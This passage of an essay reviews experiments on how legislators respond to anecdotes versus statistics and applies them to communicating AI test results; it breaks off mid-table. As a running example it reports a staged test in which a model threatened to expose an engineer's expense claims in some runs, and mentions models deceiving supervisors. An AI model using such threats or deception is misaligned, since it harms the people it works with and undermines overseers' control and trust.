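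This result runs against the assumption that politicians want anecdotes and their advisers want numbers. It also suggests that stories might reach hearings through aides, who draft many of the questions and speeches, even if members prefer data. That is speculation, and the evidence for it is thin. Only 75 legislators took part, 26% of those the team approached, so fewer than 20 on average read each brief. The 95% confidence intervals for their two ratings, 3.6 to 4.6 and 2.6 to 3.6, touch at 3.6. Petkovic and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias because so many people did not respond.

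Legislators may also have given the answer that sounded best. In the companion paper, they rated scientific evidence as highly as their constituents' needs when choosing which health issues to work on, and the researchers warned that both answers are socially desirable. The telephone survey in *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use* (Morshed, Dodson and colleagues, 2017) has the same weakness. In it, 265 state legislators interested in cancer policy gave high priority to good presentation, a category that included both cost-effectiveness data and a story relevant to constituents. They also wanted to hear research from someone they knew or respected, as informational theories would predict.

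In a more recent trial, elected local officials each read one of four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) compared a conventional brief, one that presented the risks in more accessible figures and pictures, one with stories of people living in differently zoned areas, and one that combined the last two. The table gives the share of officials who agreed with each statement.

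| Brief | "Affected me emotionally" | "A strong reason to act" | "Likely to use it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 26% | 59% | 43% |
| Accessible risk figures | 28% | 52% | 47% |
| Stories | 39% | 32% | 37% |
| Figures and stories | 36% | 42% | 40% |

Only the middle column shows a statistically significant difference, and stories did worst on that measure. Officials who read them were much less likely to think they had a strong reason to act, even though they were, if anything, more moved. Perhaps policymakers can like a story and still notice that it is only one case. Only 331 of the 7,950 invited officials finished the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in research.

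The systematic review *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* (Ashcraft, Quinn and Brownson, 2020) cites two other studies of officials that found testimony or description as effective as data, particularly when the people concerned were sympathetic. A staged AI test usually lacks such a person. In the invented e-mail scenario, for example, the engineer is fictional and the main character is a piece of software. Results from stories about patients or wrongly arrested men may therefore overstate how much stories about AI tests move officials.

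Some experiments also change more than the format. *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* describes one brief about saving lives that tells the stories of real young people, and another about saving money that gives cost figures and no stories. If legislators prefer one brief, they may be responding to its format or to its subject. The same problem would affect a comparison of the blackmail story with a table of scores on a biology exam, because the two describe different dangers.

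Petkovic and colleagues reviewed six trials and found little sign that the form of a summary affects whether policymakers use the evidence. In one of the trials, a brief on international development led some readers who had no opinion about the strength of the evidence to form one, but it did not change the opinions of readers who already had one. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, though most of the readers were not legislators.

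### Threat and emotion

Experiments on the general public are larger and more numerous, and they help explain when a story has an advantage. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared the persuasive effect of anecdotes and statistics. Earlier research had disagreed about which is more persuasive, and the paper found that it depends on how emotionally involved people are.

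Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when the threat is severe, when the issue concerns health or when it affects the reader personally. They found that statistics persuade more in the opposite cases.

In an earlier set of experiments, Freling et al. (2014) asked people to imagine choosing between two medicines to ward off a threatening disease, one favoured by hearsay and the other by rigorous evidence. Hearsay influenced people more when they felt vulnerable, apparently because they were more emotionally engaged. Analytic thinkers were less susceptible than holistic thinkers. Legislators who are used to reading budgets or legal evidence might therefore resist anecdotes better than most people, although none of the participants were legislators.

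AI risks fall on both sides of this divide. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen concerns health and a severe threat, so an anecdote should be most persuasive there. A test of how often a model makes up legal citations concerns a milder threat, mostly to other people, so a rate should be more persuasive. The blackmail scenario is harder to place. It has nothing to do with health, but a member who has just given an AI assistant access to the office inbox may feel personally threatened by it.

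If the pattern carries over to legislators, stories will reduce the influence of rates most for the catastrophic risks that formal thresholds are meant to address. Advocates have some reason to appeal to fear either way. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* reports that emotional and threat-based language has led legislators to open more of the research they receive by e-mail.

### What people remember a day later

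Legislators often vote weeks or months after they hear a piece of evidence. What they remember by then may matter more than their first reaction, and people remember stories much better than statistics.

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) told online participants about three imaginary products, each with a number of reviews. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive, and could win money for accurate answers. They started from 50% because the researchers had told them that every share of positive reviews was equally likely.

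For one product, participants then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they saw a single randomly selected review with a description of the customer's experience. In one such description, a rude waiter served stale fish to a man called Justin, who vowed never to return. For the third product, they learned nothing more. Participants gave estimates immediately and again the next day. The final sample included 985 people.

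| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from 50%, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift from 50%, one day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Remembered the type of information and whether it was good or bad | 27% | 61% |

The statistic had slightly more effect than the story at first, but less than half as much a day later. The version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* published in 2024 reports that the effect fell by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. Only 7% of participants could repeat the exact statistic.

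The design is convincing because participants gave their first estimate immediately after reading. Stories and statistics differ in many ways, and people may reasonably draw different conclusions from them, but those differences should already show in the first estimate. Participants learned nothing new overnight, so the change from one day to the next must come from memory.

Graeber and colleagues trace most of the gap between stories and statistics to *interference*, in which similar memories get in each other's way. Fractions of positive reviews are easy to confuse with one another, while a story about stale fish and a rude waiter is easy to tell apart from one about a faulty bicycle. The gap widened as the number of products rose from one to three to six, and it nearly vanished among people who remembered what they had seen. Emotion played a smaller part. Participants remembered stories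 with neutral details 49% of the time, compared with 61% for stories with consistently good or bad details and 27% for statistics.

A legislator who follows AI hears many similar numbers. The 4 refusals in 24 questions, the 40% success rate on a hacking exercise and the 12 threats in 100 runs would interfere with one another in memory, while a story about a model threatening to expose an engineer's expense claims would stand out. Stories also interfere with one another once there are enough of them. Graeber and colleagues found that stories lost more of their effect when their details were similar, so the tenth account of a model deceiving its supervisor should fade faster than the first.

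Memory also affects which evidence people can pass on. Suppose an aide hears about a test and tells a member, who later tells a colleague. If the aide and the member each remember as well as the participants did, both will remember the gist of a story 37% of the time and the gist of a statistic 7% of the time, so the story's advantage grows from twofold to fivefold. Written notes would reduce this effect, and members often have them at hearings, so memory probably matters more in corridor conversations than in prepared speeches. After a real accident, members may be more likely to recall tests they heard about through a story, though this extrapolates from a one-day experiment to months or years.

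Memorable stories do not always mislead. In this experiment the story was a fair sample, because the computer picked the review at random. People who remembered it were often closer to the right answer the next day than people who had forgotten a better statistic. Stories about AI are rarely chosen at random, so a listener who remembers the story and forgets the rate keeps the less representative evidence.

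When the researchers asked participants to imagine a typical review as they read a statistic, the statistic had no more effect at first, but more of its effect remained the next day. By the same logic, a witness might tell the committee about the engineer and then describe what the model did in the 88 other runs, when it sorted the e-mail and sometimes objected politely, so that members have a scene to associate with the rate.

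### Stories that survive a correction

Witnesses who describe an alarming test often add that the setting was artificial, as Clark did with the blackmail test. A 2026 experiment suggests that listeners may not fully take such a caveat into account.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, had 1,500 people estimate how favourably analysts had rated each of several imaginary companies. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story supporting it. They knew there was a 50% chance that this information was about a different company. After they gave a first estimate, the researchers told them whether it was. If it was, participants should have disregarded it and returned to what they believed before seeing it.

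They ended about 1 percentage point away with the recommendation alone and 4.2 points away with a story. The effect persisted when the researchers made the correction harder to miss, and even when they said beforehand that the story was irrelevant. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. Video had a somewhat larger effect than text, though the difference could have been due to chance.

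Emotional tone mattered more here than in the memory experiment. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with neutral ones, the extra effect disappeared. They argue that a vivid, one-sided story makes people imagine the company, which biases their view before they weigh the evidence, and that a later correction removes the evidence but not the bias. A flat description of a test run should therefore have less lasting influence than one in which the model "schemes" and "blackmails", even if both come with the same caveat.

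Unlike a false story, a staged AI test provides some evidence, because the model really did behave that way. Listeners who are told the test was staged therefore need to give the result less weight, which may be harder than giving it none. Still, the effect was only four percentage points, which would rarely change a vote.

People who communicate evidence seem to know that words persuade. Musolff and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michael Thaler and co-authors in which experts were much more likely to use language instead of numbers when they wanted to persuade someone than when they wanted to inform them. A listener therefore has some reason to wonder what a missing number would have been, although witnesses and reporters also leave out numbers to save time or space.

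### A direct test with legislators

The experiments make it plausible that an AI episode gets a legislator's attention, stays in memory longer than a rate, and persuades best when the threat feels severe. They give much less reason to think it changes a settled position, because the studies of officials measured clicks and stated intentions, and the clearest results on belief come from members of the public judging restaurants and companies, with no party or voters to answer to and no record to defend.

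A direct test would randomly assign legislators to receive the same AI test result as an episode, as a rate, as both or not at all. Researchers would record each legislator's position beforehand, ask again some weeks later, and then track sponsorship and votes. None of these teams ran such a test, which is hard for practical reasons.

The main obstacle to testing anecdotes on legislators is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 legislators in each of two groups. The US Congress has 535 members. Even if all of them took part, a trial could reliably detect only a shift of about 12 points or more, which would be a large effect for one anecdote. State legislatures have more than 7,000 members between them, but they vote on different bills. Legislators also talk to each other, so a good story would soon reach the control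 group.

Legislators' stated positions are easier to study than their votes, because researchers can ask legislators in many states about the same proposal. Trials that give legislators research have also measured support for actual bills, but they generally compare a briefing with no briefing, so they don't test whether a story would have worked as well as a statistic.

Readers' interest in statistics probably also depends on the decision they have to make. In one of the trials that Petkovic and colleagues reviewed, members of a medical guideline panel compared two layouts of the same evidence and preferred the one that showed how often each outcome had occurred, because they needed those rates to write recommendations. A legislator doesn't need rates to make an opening statement, but does need them to decide what failure rate a bill should tolerate. An experiment that gave legislators that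 decision might show much more interest in numbers than one that counts clicks.

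## Experiments on whether evidence changes politicians' minds

Even if a witness gave a committee both the story and the rate, members could still misread the rate because they dislike what it implies. Researchers in Denmark tested for this by giving politicians figures with only one correct reading. Other teams briefed legislators on real bills, put researchers in touch with congressional offices, or told mayors about policies that work. The Danish results are discouraging and most of the others are mildly encouraging, partly because the teams asked politicians to do very different things.

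### Figures with one right answer

In November 2014 Martin Baekgaard and co-authors invited all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils to take an online survey, and 954 responded. Danish councils are responsible for schools, roads and elderly care, and their members regularly decide whether to hire private suppliers for this work. Danish parties have fought over that question for decades. The researchers first asked councillors whether they preferred public or private provision.

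Later in the survey, councillors saw a small table of invented figures on two schools and had to say which one had performed better. The table gave numbers of parents, so they had to work out the rates themselves. Suppose 126 parents at one school are satisfied and 24 are not, while at the other 300 are satisfied and 100 are not. The second school has more satisfied parents, but the first has the higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 75%. (The counts are made up for this example, but the two rates are those in the experiment.)

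Some councillors saw figures for schools labelled A and B. Others saw the same figures with the schools labelled "public" and "private", and the researchers swapped the numbers so that each type of school came out ahead for some councillors. They also ran a parallel version about road maintenance.

With neutral labels, 73% to 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their attitudes to private provision made no difference. With the public and private labels, an estimated 84% to 98% of councillors whose views the figures suited best read them correctly, compared with only 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most. The low end of that range is below the 50% expected from guessing. Haste or poor arithmetic can't explain that, because neither would push people towards the answer they prefer.

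The bias appeared for roads as well as schools, although one of the four comparisons was not statistically significant. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar pattern.

This is strong evidence of motivated reasoning. The councillors were asked only what the table showed, so their experience of private schools should not have affected their answers, even if it might reasonably lead them to give one table little weight. One reason for doubt is that nothing depended on the answers. Some councillors may have used the question to show support for their side, and might have read real figures more carefully before a real decision.

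The same councillors also compared public and private rehabilitation centres, using success rates for one, three or five kinds of injury. For each injury, one type of centre succeeded in about 83% of cases and the other in about 75%, so all the additional figures favoured the same type of centre. The researchers expected these additional figures to weaken the influence of the councillors' attitudes.

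They found the reverse. When the private centres did better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors who most liked that result and those who most disliked it grew from 28 percentage points with one row of evidence to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the result, whose share of correct answers rose from about 77% to 92%, while those who disliked it changed little. More evidence therefore reassured councillors who liked the result without persuading those who most needed persuading, though it didn't clearly make anyone more wrong. The gap grew by about as much when the public centres did better, but that increase could have been due to chance, so the finding that more evidence widens the gap is less secure than the finding of bias itself.

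Baekgaard and co-authors suggest several reasons. Five rows of unwelcome evidence may cause more discomfort than one, or readers with too much to take in may rely on the parts that fit what they already think. A system card with hundreds of results gives readers far more opportunity to do that than a five-row table.

### Having to justify an answer

Earlier experiments with students and other members of the public found that people reason more carefully when they must justify their conclusions. Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan tested whether this is also true of politicians. They gave 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public similar figures about two suppliers of elder care. Some participants were told in advance that they would have to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better. The table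 shows the estimated share who read the figures correctly.

| | Figures suit prior attitudes | Figures clash with prior attitudes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Politicians, justification | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, justification | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to justify themselves made politicians more biased. It seems to have made citizens less biased, although the evidence for that is marginal. In a separate experiment, politicians who had to justify themselves spent 21% longer looking at the information, so they were not simply being careless.

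The increase came from councillors with at least five years in office, who showed a strong effect. Those who had won their first election a year earlier showed none. The experienced councillors tended to cite the figures in their written arguments when the figures suited them, and more often wrote about something else, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. Christensen and Moynihan treat these comparisons as exploratory, but the results fit the idea that politicians learn on the job to defend a position because voters punish them for changing it.

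Christensen and other co-authors had already found that politicians can accept a figure but change which outcomes they say matter. Left-leaning politicians usually ranked pupils' academic results below their well-being, but reversed the order when they saw evidence that public schools did better academically. However good an AI test is, a legislator can do the same with its results, by accepting that the model threatened the engineer in 12 of 100 runs and then arguing that the real danger is falling behind China.

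The two Danish papers do not independently confirm each other, because both teams invited the same 2,445 councillors in late 2014 and probably studied many of the same people.

### Briefings on real bills

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment in a US state legislature that was much more realistic than tests using invented figures about schools, because it involved bills that legislators had to support or oppose in public. A staff member of the veterans' caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, gave 76 legislators one-to-one briefings on pending bills. Zelizer randomly chose four of the 16 bills for each legislator's briefings, so he could compare what the same person did with and without a briefing. The staff member explained the problem, the current law and the likely cost, and told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the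 bills.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on, compared with 8.1% of the others. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer called this a modest effect, at about one new cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. Cosponsorship is nevertheless a public commitment to a real bill, which few other experiments have measured.

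The effect depended heavily on legislators' existing leanings, which Zelizer measured by how often they had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Legislators who seldom did so hardly responded to the briefings. Those with an average record were about twice as likely to cosponsor after a briefing (10.7% against 5.1%), and the difference was larger among the sponsor's usual allies. The information helped legislators take the position they already leaned towards and widened the division between likely supporters and everyone else. This still counts as a weak form of change by the test for influence set out earlier, because many of these legislators would otherwise have taken no position.

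One bill had a serious drafting error, so its briefing was negative. Of the legislators who had not heard the briefing, 93% voted for the bill, and support was 17 percentage points lower among those who had. This is rare experimental evidence that information changed votes, but it is weak. Only about 20 legislators heard the briefing, so the difference amounts to three or four votes, some of them probably abstentions. Zelizer also singled out this bill after the fact, because it was the only one that anybody opposed on the floor. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so the briefed legislators may have withheld support because of a flaw that no longer existed, much as people in the memory experiments kept believing part of a story after it was corrected.

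A legislator convinced by evidence may also influence colleagues. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) reports that legislators' positions depend on those of their colleagues, so a briefing can affect members who never received it. Counting the people who read a test report would then understate its influence. That influence is also harder to trace, since a legislator reached indirectly may know only that a trusted colleague supports the bill.

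*Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Legislators responded more when the briefer was a nonpartisan member of the legislative staff than when it was a passionate citizen advocate or a professional lobbyist.

Zelizer chose a favourable setting. Few legislators want to oppose veterans, and no registered lobbyist in the state represented veterans. The part-time members also had little staff of their own. He doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous and divisive law.

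### Research language in bills and posts

Members of Congress have more staff and stronger party leaders. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme based at Pennsylvania State University, asks their staff what they need to know and then arranges meetings with suitable researchers. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the programme in what they describe as the first randomised trial of its kind in Congress (*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, 2021). They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to either the programme or a control group that received only publicly available research materials. The trial focused on policy on children and families.

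After about six months, staff in the supported offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than staff in the control group did. Understanding issues is a conceptual use of research, though the ratings may show only that staff said they valued it. The programme made no detectable difference to how much they valued research for making specific decisions or for arguing for and against existing proposals. Staff knew what the study was about and had just received help from researchers, so politeness may explain some of the 7% difference.

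The programme also changed the bills that offices wrote. About 23% more of the supported offices introduced a bill on children and families that contained research language, and 21% fewer introduced one without it. The total number of offices introducing bills on children and families did not differ. These figures come from the public record, so they can't be explained by offices giving polite answers.

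However, Crowley and colleagues counted calls for new studies as "research language", along with references to scientific findings. An AI bill ordering a federal agency to study deception in language models would therefore count even if its drafter had never read any existing test results. Legislators can also ask for a study to put off a decision.

Two of the researchers, Crowley and Scott, report in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023), an article for *Issues in Science and Technology*, that federal bills on behavioural health that cited scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law than those that did not. Unlike the trial's result, this is only a correlation. A sponsor who seriously wants a bill to pass will give it more staff time, which should produce both more citations and more votes.

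*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023) reports a later trial by the same research centre, which tested a cheaper method. Academics e-mailed fact sheets to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and to their staff, once or twice a week during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Another 1,016 legislators received nothing. The researchers then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research.

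Legislators who received the fact sheets wrote 24% more posts with such phrases, although the true figure could plausibly be from 4% to 48%. That is about one extra post for every four legislators over 16 months. Posts with statistical or analytical terms rose by 67%, while posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 69%. The paper's abstract gives the fall as 31%, but the reported ratio of 0.31 means these posts fell to 31% of the control group's level. Perhaps legislators who had plenty of research saw less need to ask for more.

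The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate or what positions legislators took in them. A legislator who cited a study would have raised the count whether they were defending a mask mandate or attacking it. The trial therefore shows that a steady supply of research makes legislators sound more scientific in public, but not whether it changes their minds or gives them more support for views they already hold.

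### Mayors who learned and acted

Some of the strongest evidence that politicians learn comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments, one on beliefs and one on policy (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021).

In the belief experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give up some of them to learn the result of a real study of such a programme. Nearly all offered some, and the average offer was about 45 tickets, worth perhaps $36. By contrast, Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found that most state legislators in a US field experiment did not care to learn what the public thought.

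After seeing the study, officials estimated the effect again. On average their new estimate followed a simple rule:

new estimate = ⅔ × old estimate + ⅓ × the study's result

An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (a common unit for test scores) and read a study that found 0.7 would, on average, revise the estimate to 0.5. Responses varied widely. About 28% of officials did not change their estimates at all, and 13% moved past the study's result. Rounding explains some of these cases, because officials could only answer in steps of 0.1.

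Hjort and colleagues looked for confirmation bias and found none. Officials gave no extra weight to studies that reinforced an unusually high or low estimate, and if anything gave them slightly less. They also responded no more to good news about the programme than to bad.

They responded too little to the size of a study. The variance of a study's random error is inversely proportional to the number of participants, so for someone updating by Bayes' rule, the ratio of the weight on the study to the weight on the old estimate should rise in proportion to that number. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, so this ratio should have been 10.9 times as high, but it was 1.8 times as high. For two American studies, the ratio should have been 37.9 times as high for the larger one, but it was 5.4 times as high.

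If legislators are as insensitive to sample size as the Brazilian officials were in the Colombian comparison, a rate from many AI test runs might persuade them only slightly more than a result from a few. Suppose a legislator gives a test of 10 runs a weight of 10% and leaves 90% on their earlier view. If the number of runs is the only difference, a test of 100 runs deserves a weight of about 53%, but a legislator this insensitive would give it about 17%.

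The policy experiment took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. Hjort and colleagues invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had received invitations asked each municipality whether it sent reminders.

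In the control group, 32% of municipalities used the letters. A mayor's attendance at the session raised the chance by about 10 percentage points, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. Among all the mayors invited, including those who did not attend, the average increase was about 4 points. Tax officials' beliefs about the letters also became more accurate, which suggests that mayors passed on what they had learned.

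This looks like instrumental use of research, although the researchers cannot rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. They also picked a policy that is easy to adopt, since reminder letters cost little, bring in money and offend few people, and a Brazilian mayor can order them without winning a vote.

*Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, by García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, reports a later experiment in Spain, which shows that much depends on who sends the evidence, even when the policy is cheap and uncontroversial. The experiment covered 5,678 municipalities and sent research to local policymakers. According to the la Caixa Foundation, a Spanish charity that published an account of the study, the research was about improving the town's Wikipedia page, which can attract tourists who spend more. It came from one of two think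 tanks or two newspapers with opposing ideologies, or from a prestigious foreign university.

When the sender shared the policymakers' ideology, adoption rose by 65% compared with towns that were sent nothing, but it did not rise when the sender came from the opposite side. Think tanks and newspapers were equally effective. Policymakers were just as likely to look at the information when it came from an opponent, so they seem to have read it and then not acted on it. Wikipedia pages are not a left-right issue, so the policymakers must have been reacting to the sender.

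### Why the results differ

The experiments are easier to reconcile when set side by side by what politicians had at stake and what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Existing commitment | Cost of responding | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baekgaard and co-authors, Denmark | Strong, partisan | Admitting that the other side's supplier did better | Reading of a table, biased by attitude |
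| Zelizer, US state | Mild, mostly favourable | A public signature | Cosponsorship, mainly by likely supporters |
| Crowley and colleagues, Congress | Varied | Some drafting work | Wording of bills |
| Hjort and colleagues, Brazil, beliefs | An estimate, with little attached to it | None | Estimates, by a third of the distance |
| Hjort and colleagues, Brazil, policy | Little | A cheap letter | Adoption of the policy |

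Prior commitment explains much of the difference between the Brazilian officials and the Danish councillors. The Brazilians started with only a guess about test scores, which a politician can revise without losing face, while the Danes started with a belief about the proper role of the state, which many of them had defended in elections. The bias appeared even on road maintenance, a fairly dull topic, because the words "public" and "private" were enough to connect the figures to the old argument about the state's role.

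Another difference between the tasks, unrelated to ideology, is that Hjort and colleagues told officials the size of the effect, while the Danish researchers made councillors calculate the rates. People who must calculate can stop early if they like their first impression and look for a mistake if they don't. Printing "84%" and "75%" in the table might remove some of the bias in the Danish study. But politicians who read the numbers correctly can still call them unimportant, as the politicians in Christensen's school study did.

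A mayor persuaded by the evidence can send the tax letters, but on most legislation a persuaded legislator has to find a majority and may have to defy a party leader or a donor. A change in belief that is enough to change a town's policy may therefore not change a vote in Congress.

A trial that measures wording will find effects more easily than one that measures votes, because inserting a reference into a bill is easier than abandoning the bill. The encouraging American trials mostly found changes in wording, and the best evidence on votes comes from a single flawed bill about veterans.

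### AI tests while positions are still forming

On this evidence, AI test results are likely to have most influence on legislators who have not taken a public position, when someone they trust presents the result and the action it suggests is easy to take, such as holding a hearing, cosponsoring a bill or adding a reporting duty. Even legislators who believed the result would be less likely to back a burdensome licensing law.

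Being new only partly protects an issue from motivated reasoning. A legislator may have no opinion about deceptive models but firm ones about regulating business, competing with China or the power of technology companies. If an AI test is presented as an argument for regulation, legislators read it in light of those older attitudes, just as Danish politicians read figures on road repair in light of their views on privatisation. They are more likely to be even-handed about results that favour no particular side, such as whether a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, but only until a party adopts those results.

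As a precaution suggested by the Danish placebo groups, committee staff could show members results for "model A" and "model B" and ask which is safer before revealing that one is American and the other Chinese, or that one comes from a company a member dislikes. This would help with comparisons between models, but not with the larger question of whether the law should restrict any of them.

The source of the information also matters, as informational theories predict. Zelizer's briefings came from the legislature's own staff, and in Spain information from the other side's institutions had no effect. AI test results might therefore persuade more legislators if they came from a committee's staff or a public testing institute rather than from a developer, unless the institute has become a partisan symbol.

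Even a receptive legislator will probably need more than one test result to change their position. Suppose a member believes that a model would threaten someone in 2% of runs of a test scenario, and would support a new safeguard if they believed the figure was above 10%. A well-run test finds 12%. If the member updates like the average Brazilian official, their estimate rises to 5.3%, which is still below 10%. A second independent test with the same result raises it to 7.6%, a third to 9.0%, and a fourth to just past 10%. It might take more tests than that, because the officials in Brazil gave the second study about 30% less weight than the first.

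Whether evidence changes a politician's mind also depends on the setting. Brazilian officials revised their estimates alone on a tablet, and Zelizer's legislators talked privately with one staff member. A committee hearing is closer to the condition in which Danish politicians became more biased, because members must defend their views in front of opponents, and many members have years of practice at it. Legislators may therefore be least likely to change their minds in hearings, where they most often mention AI tests. A newly elected member reading a staff memo may be more likely to do so than a committee chair questioning a witness.

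## Studies of what legislatures cite and whom they hear

Experiments show how politicians respond to evidence that researchers give them. In a working legislature, a committee chair, a staff member or a witness advocating a cause usually chooses the evidence. Political scientists have studied these choices through witness lists, transcripts, committee reports and speeches. These records cover decades of Congress, which no experiment could, but nobody assigned the evidence at random, so causes are much harder to identify.

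### Who testifies

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, contains the largest collection of data on congressional witnesses. It lists 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018, sorted by employer. Government agencies supplied about 25% of the witnesses, corporations 9%, and think tanks and universities 8%. The committee chair has the final say over who testifies, although the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day.

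The choice of witnesses affects what kind of testimony a committee hears. Ban and colleagues call testimony "analytical" if it makes claims about a policy that could turn out to be false, rather than telling anecdotes or describing personal experience. They estimated how analytical each witness's testimony was in House hearings from 1997 onwards, using the share of certain keywords, many of them related to reasoning. Agency officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and representatives of religious bodies scored lowest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an agency official used about 32 more of these keywords than a private citizen. The gap is modest, and a keyword count can't distinguish good analysis from bad. A witness who told the story of the blackmailing model in technical language might score well.

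Committees call different witnesses depending on whether a hearing is about a specific bill. Hearings without a bill draw larger shares of their witnesses from agencies, universities, think tanks and corporations. Hearings on a specific bill have more witnesses and a wider mix, with more from trade associations, labour unions and membership groups. Ban and colleagues explain this by the chair's incentives. A chair who has not taken a position is free to learn, while a chair with a bill to pass needs to know who will support it and to build a case. In a later essay on their research, *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025), they add that legislators pick witnesses who suit their goals, so hearings can distort policymaking as well as inform it.

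If this pattern holds for AI, early hearings will contain both more test results and more undecided members, which will make it harder to detect whether the results persuade anyone. Some of those members will later support a bill, and it will look as though the results persuaded them, even if they would have supported it anyway. The chair also chooses the witnesses, so the test results presented at a hearing will tend to agree with what the chair already thinks.

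When the president's party does not control the House, the share of witnesses from agencies falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by about 2 points, from an average of 9.3%. The drop in agency witnesses occurs mainly on issues that the president has stressed in State of the Union speeches. A committee run by the other party would probably also be less inclined to invite an AI testing institute inside the executive branch, however good its tests were.

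Congress had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Afterward, the share of research witnesses at the two House committees that had relied on the office most fell by at least 24% relative to other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest that the office's staff had helped committees find scientists and make sense of their disagreements. Because only two committees were affected, it is hard to rule out other changes at those committees in the same years, but the explanation is plausible. A committee with no staff who can interpret an AI system card may also not know which outside experts to ask about it.

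### Questions asked for display

An invited expert may still face speeches instead of questions. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, compares how members of Congress treat researchers and other witnesses in hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018. It uses two measures of a member's questioning. Grandstanding is the intensity of the political messages in what the member says, and statements that score low on it are mostly procedural remarks or requests for information. Analytical engagement is how far the member engages with the substance.

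Members of both parties grandstand more when they question researchers, especially when the researchers come from think tanks or the issue is polarised. Republicans grandstand more than Democrats and engage less analytically, most of all with university scholars. Members whose constituents have less formal education also grandstand more towards researchers. These findings are averages over many subjects, and committees may be more likely to call researchers to heated hearings. A member who grandstands at a hearing can still learn from the written testimony.

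A witness testifying about AI tests may therefore get few chances to supply the missing detail. If a member uses five minutes to denounce a model's behaviour, nobody asks how many test runs it occurred in.

### The papers each party cites

Researchers can also study the use of evidence through citations. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (*Science*, 2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang matched the references in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 think-tank publications to a database of scientific papers. The share of documents that cited any science rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020.

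Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Publications from clearly left-wing think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from clearly right-wing ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the following two-year term. The committee's subject stayed roughly the same, so the change must have come largely from who was in charge and what they wanted to discuss.

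Trust may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96% of Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Republican committees did not make up the difference by calling more witnesses from outside research. Furnas and colleagues also found no sign that extra grandstanding explained the difference.

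The parties also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. In one matched pair of documents on the minimum wage, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank cited 62 papers between them and had only one in common. The left-leaning think tank cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, and the right-leaning one cited research on jobs, so each could reach a one-sided conclusion without misreporting anything.

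### What chance alone would produce

Partisanship does not explain most of the gap between the 5% overlap and full overlap, because a paper that only one document cites cannot have citations from both parties. Furnas and colleagues therefore estimated how much overlap would occur if party made no difference. Their null model shuffles the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations each paper received and the number each party made. Repeating the shuffle many times gives an expected overlap.

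A simple approximation shows how this works. If a share *p* of all citations comes from Democrats, then for a paper with *k* citations:

chance that both parties cite it = 1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose that *p* is 60%.

| Citations to the paper | Expected chance that both parties cite it |
|---|---|
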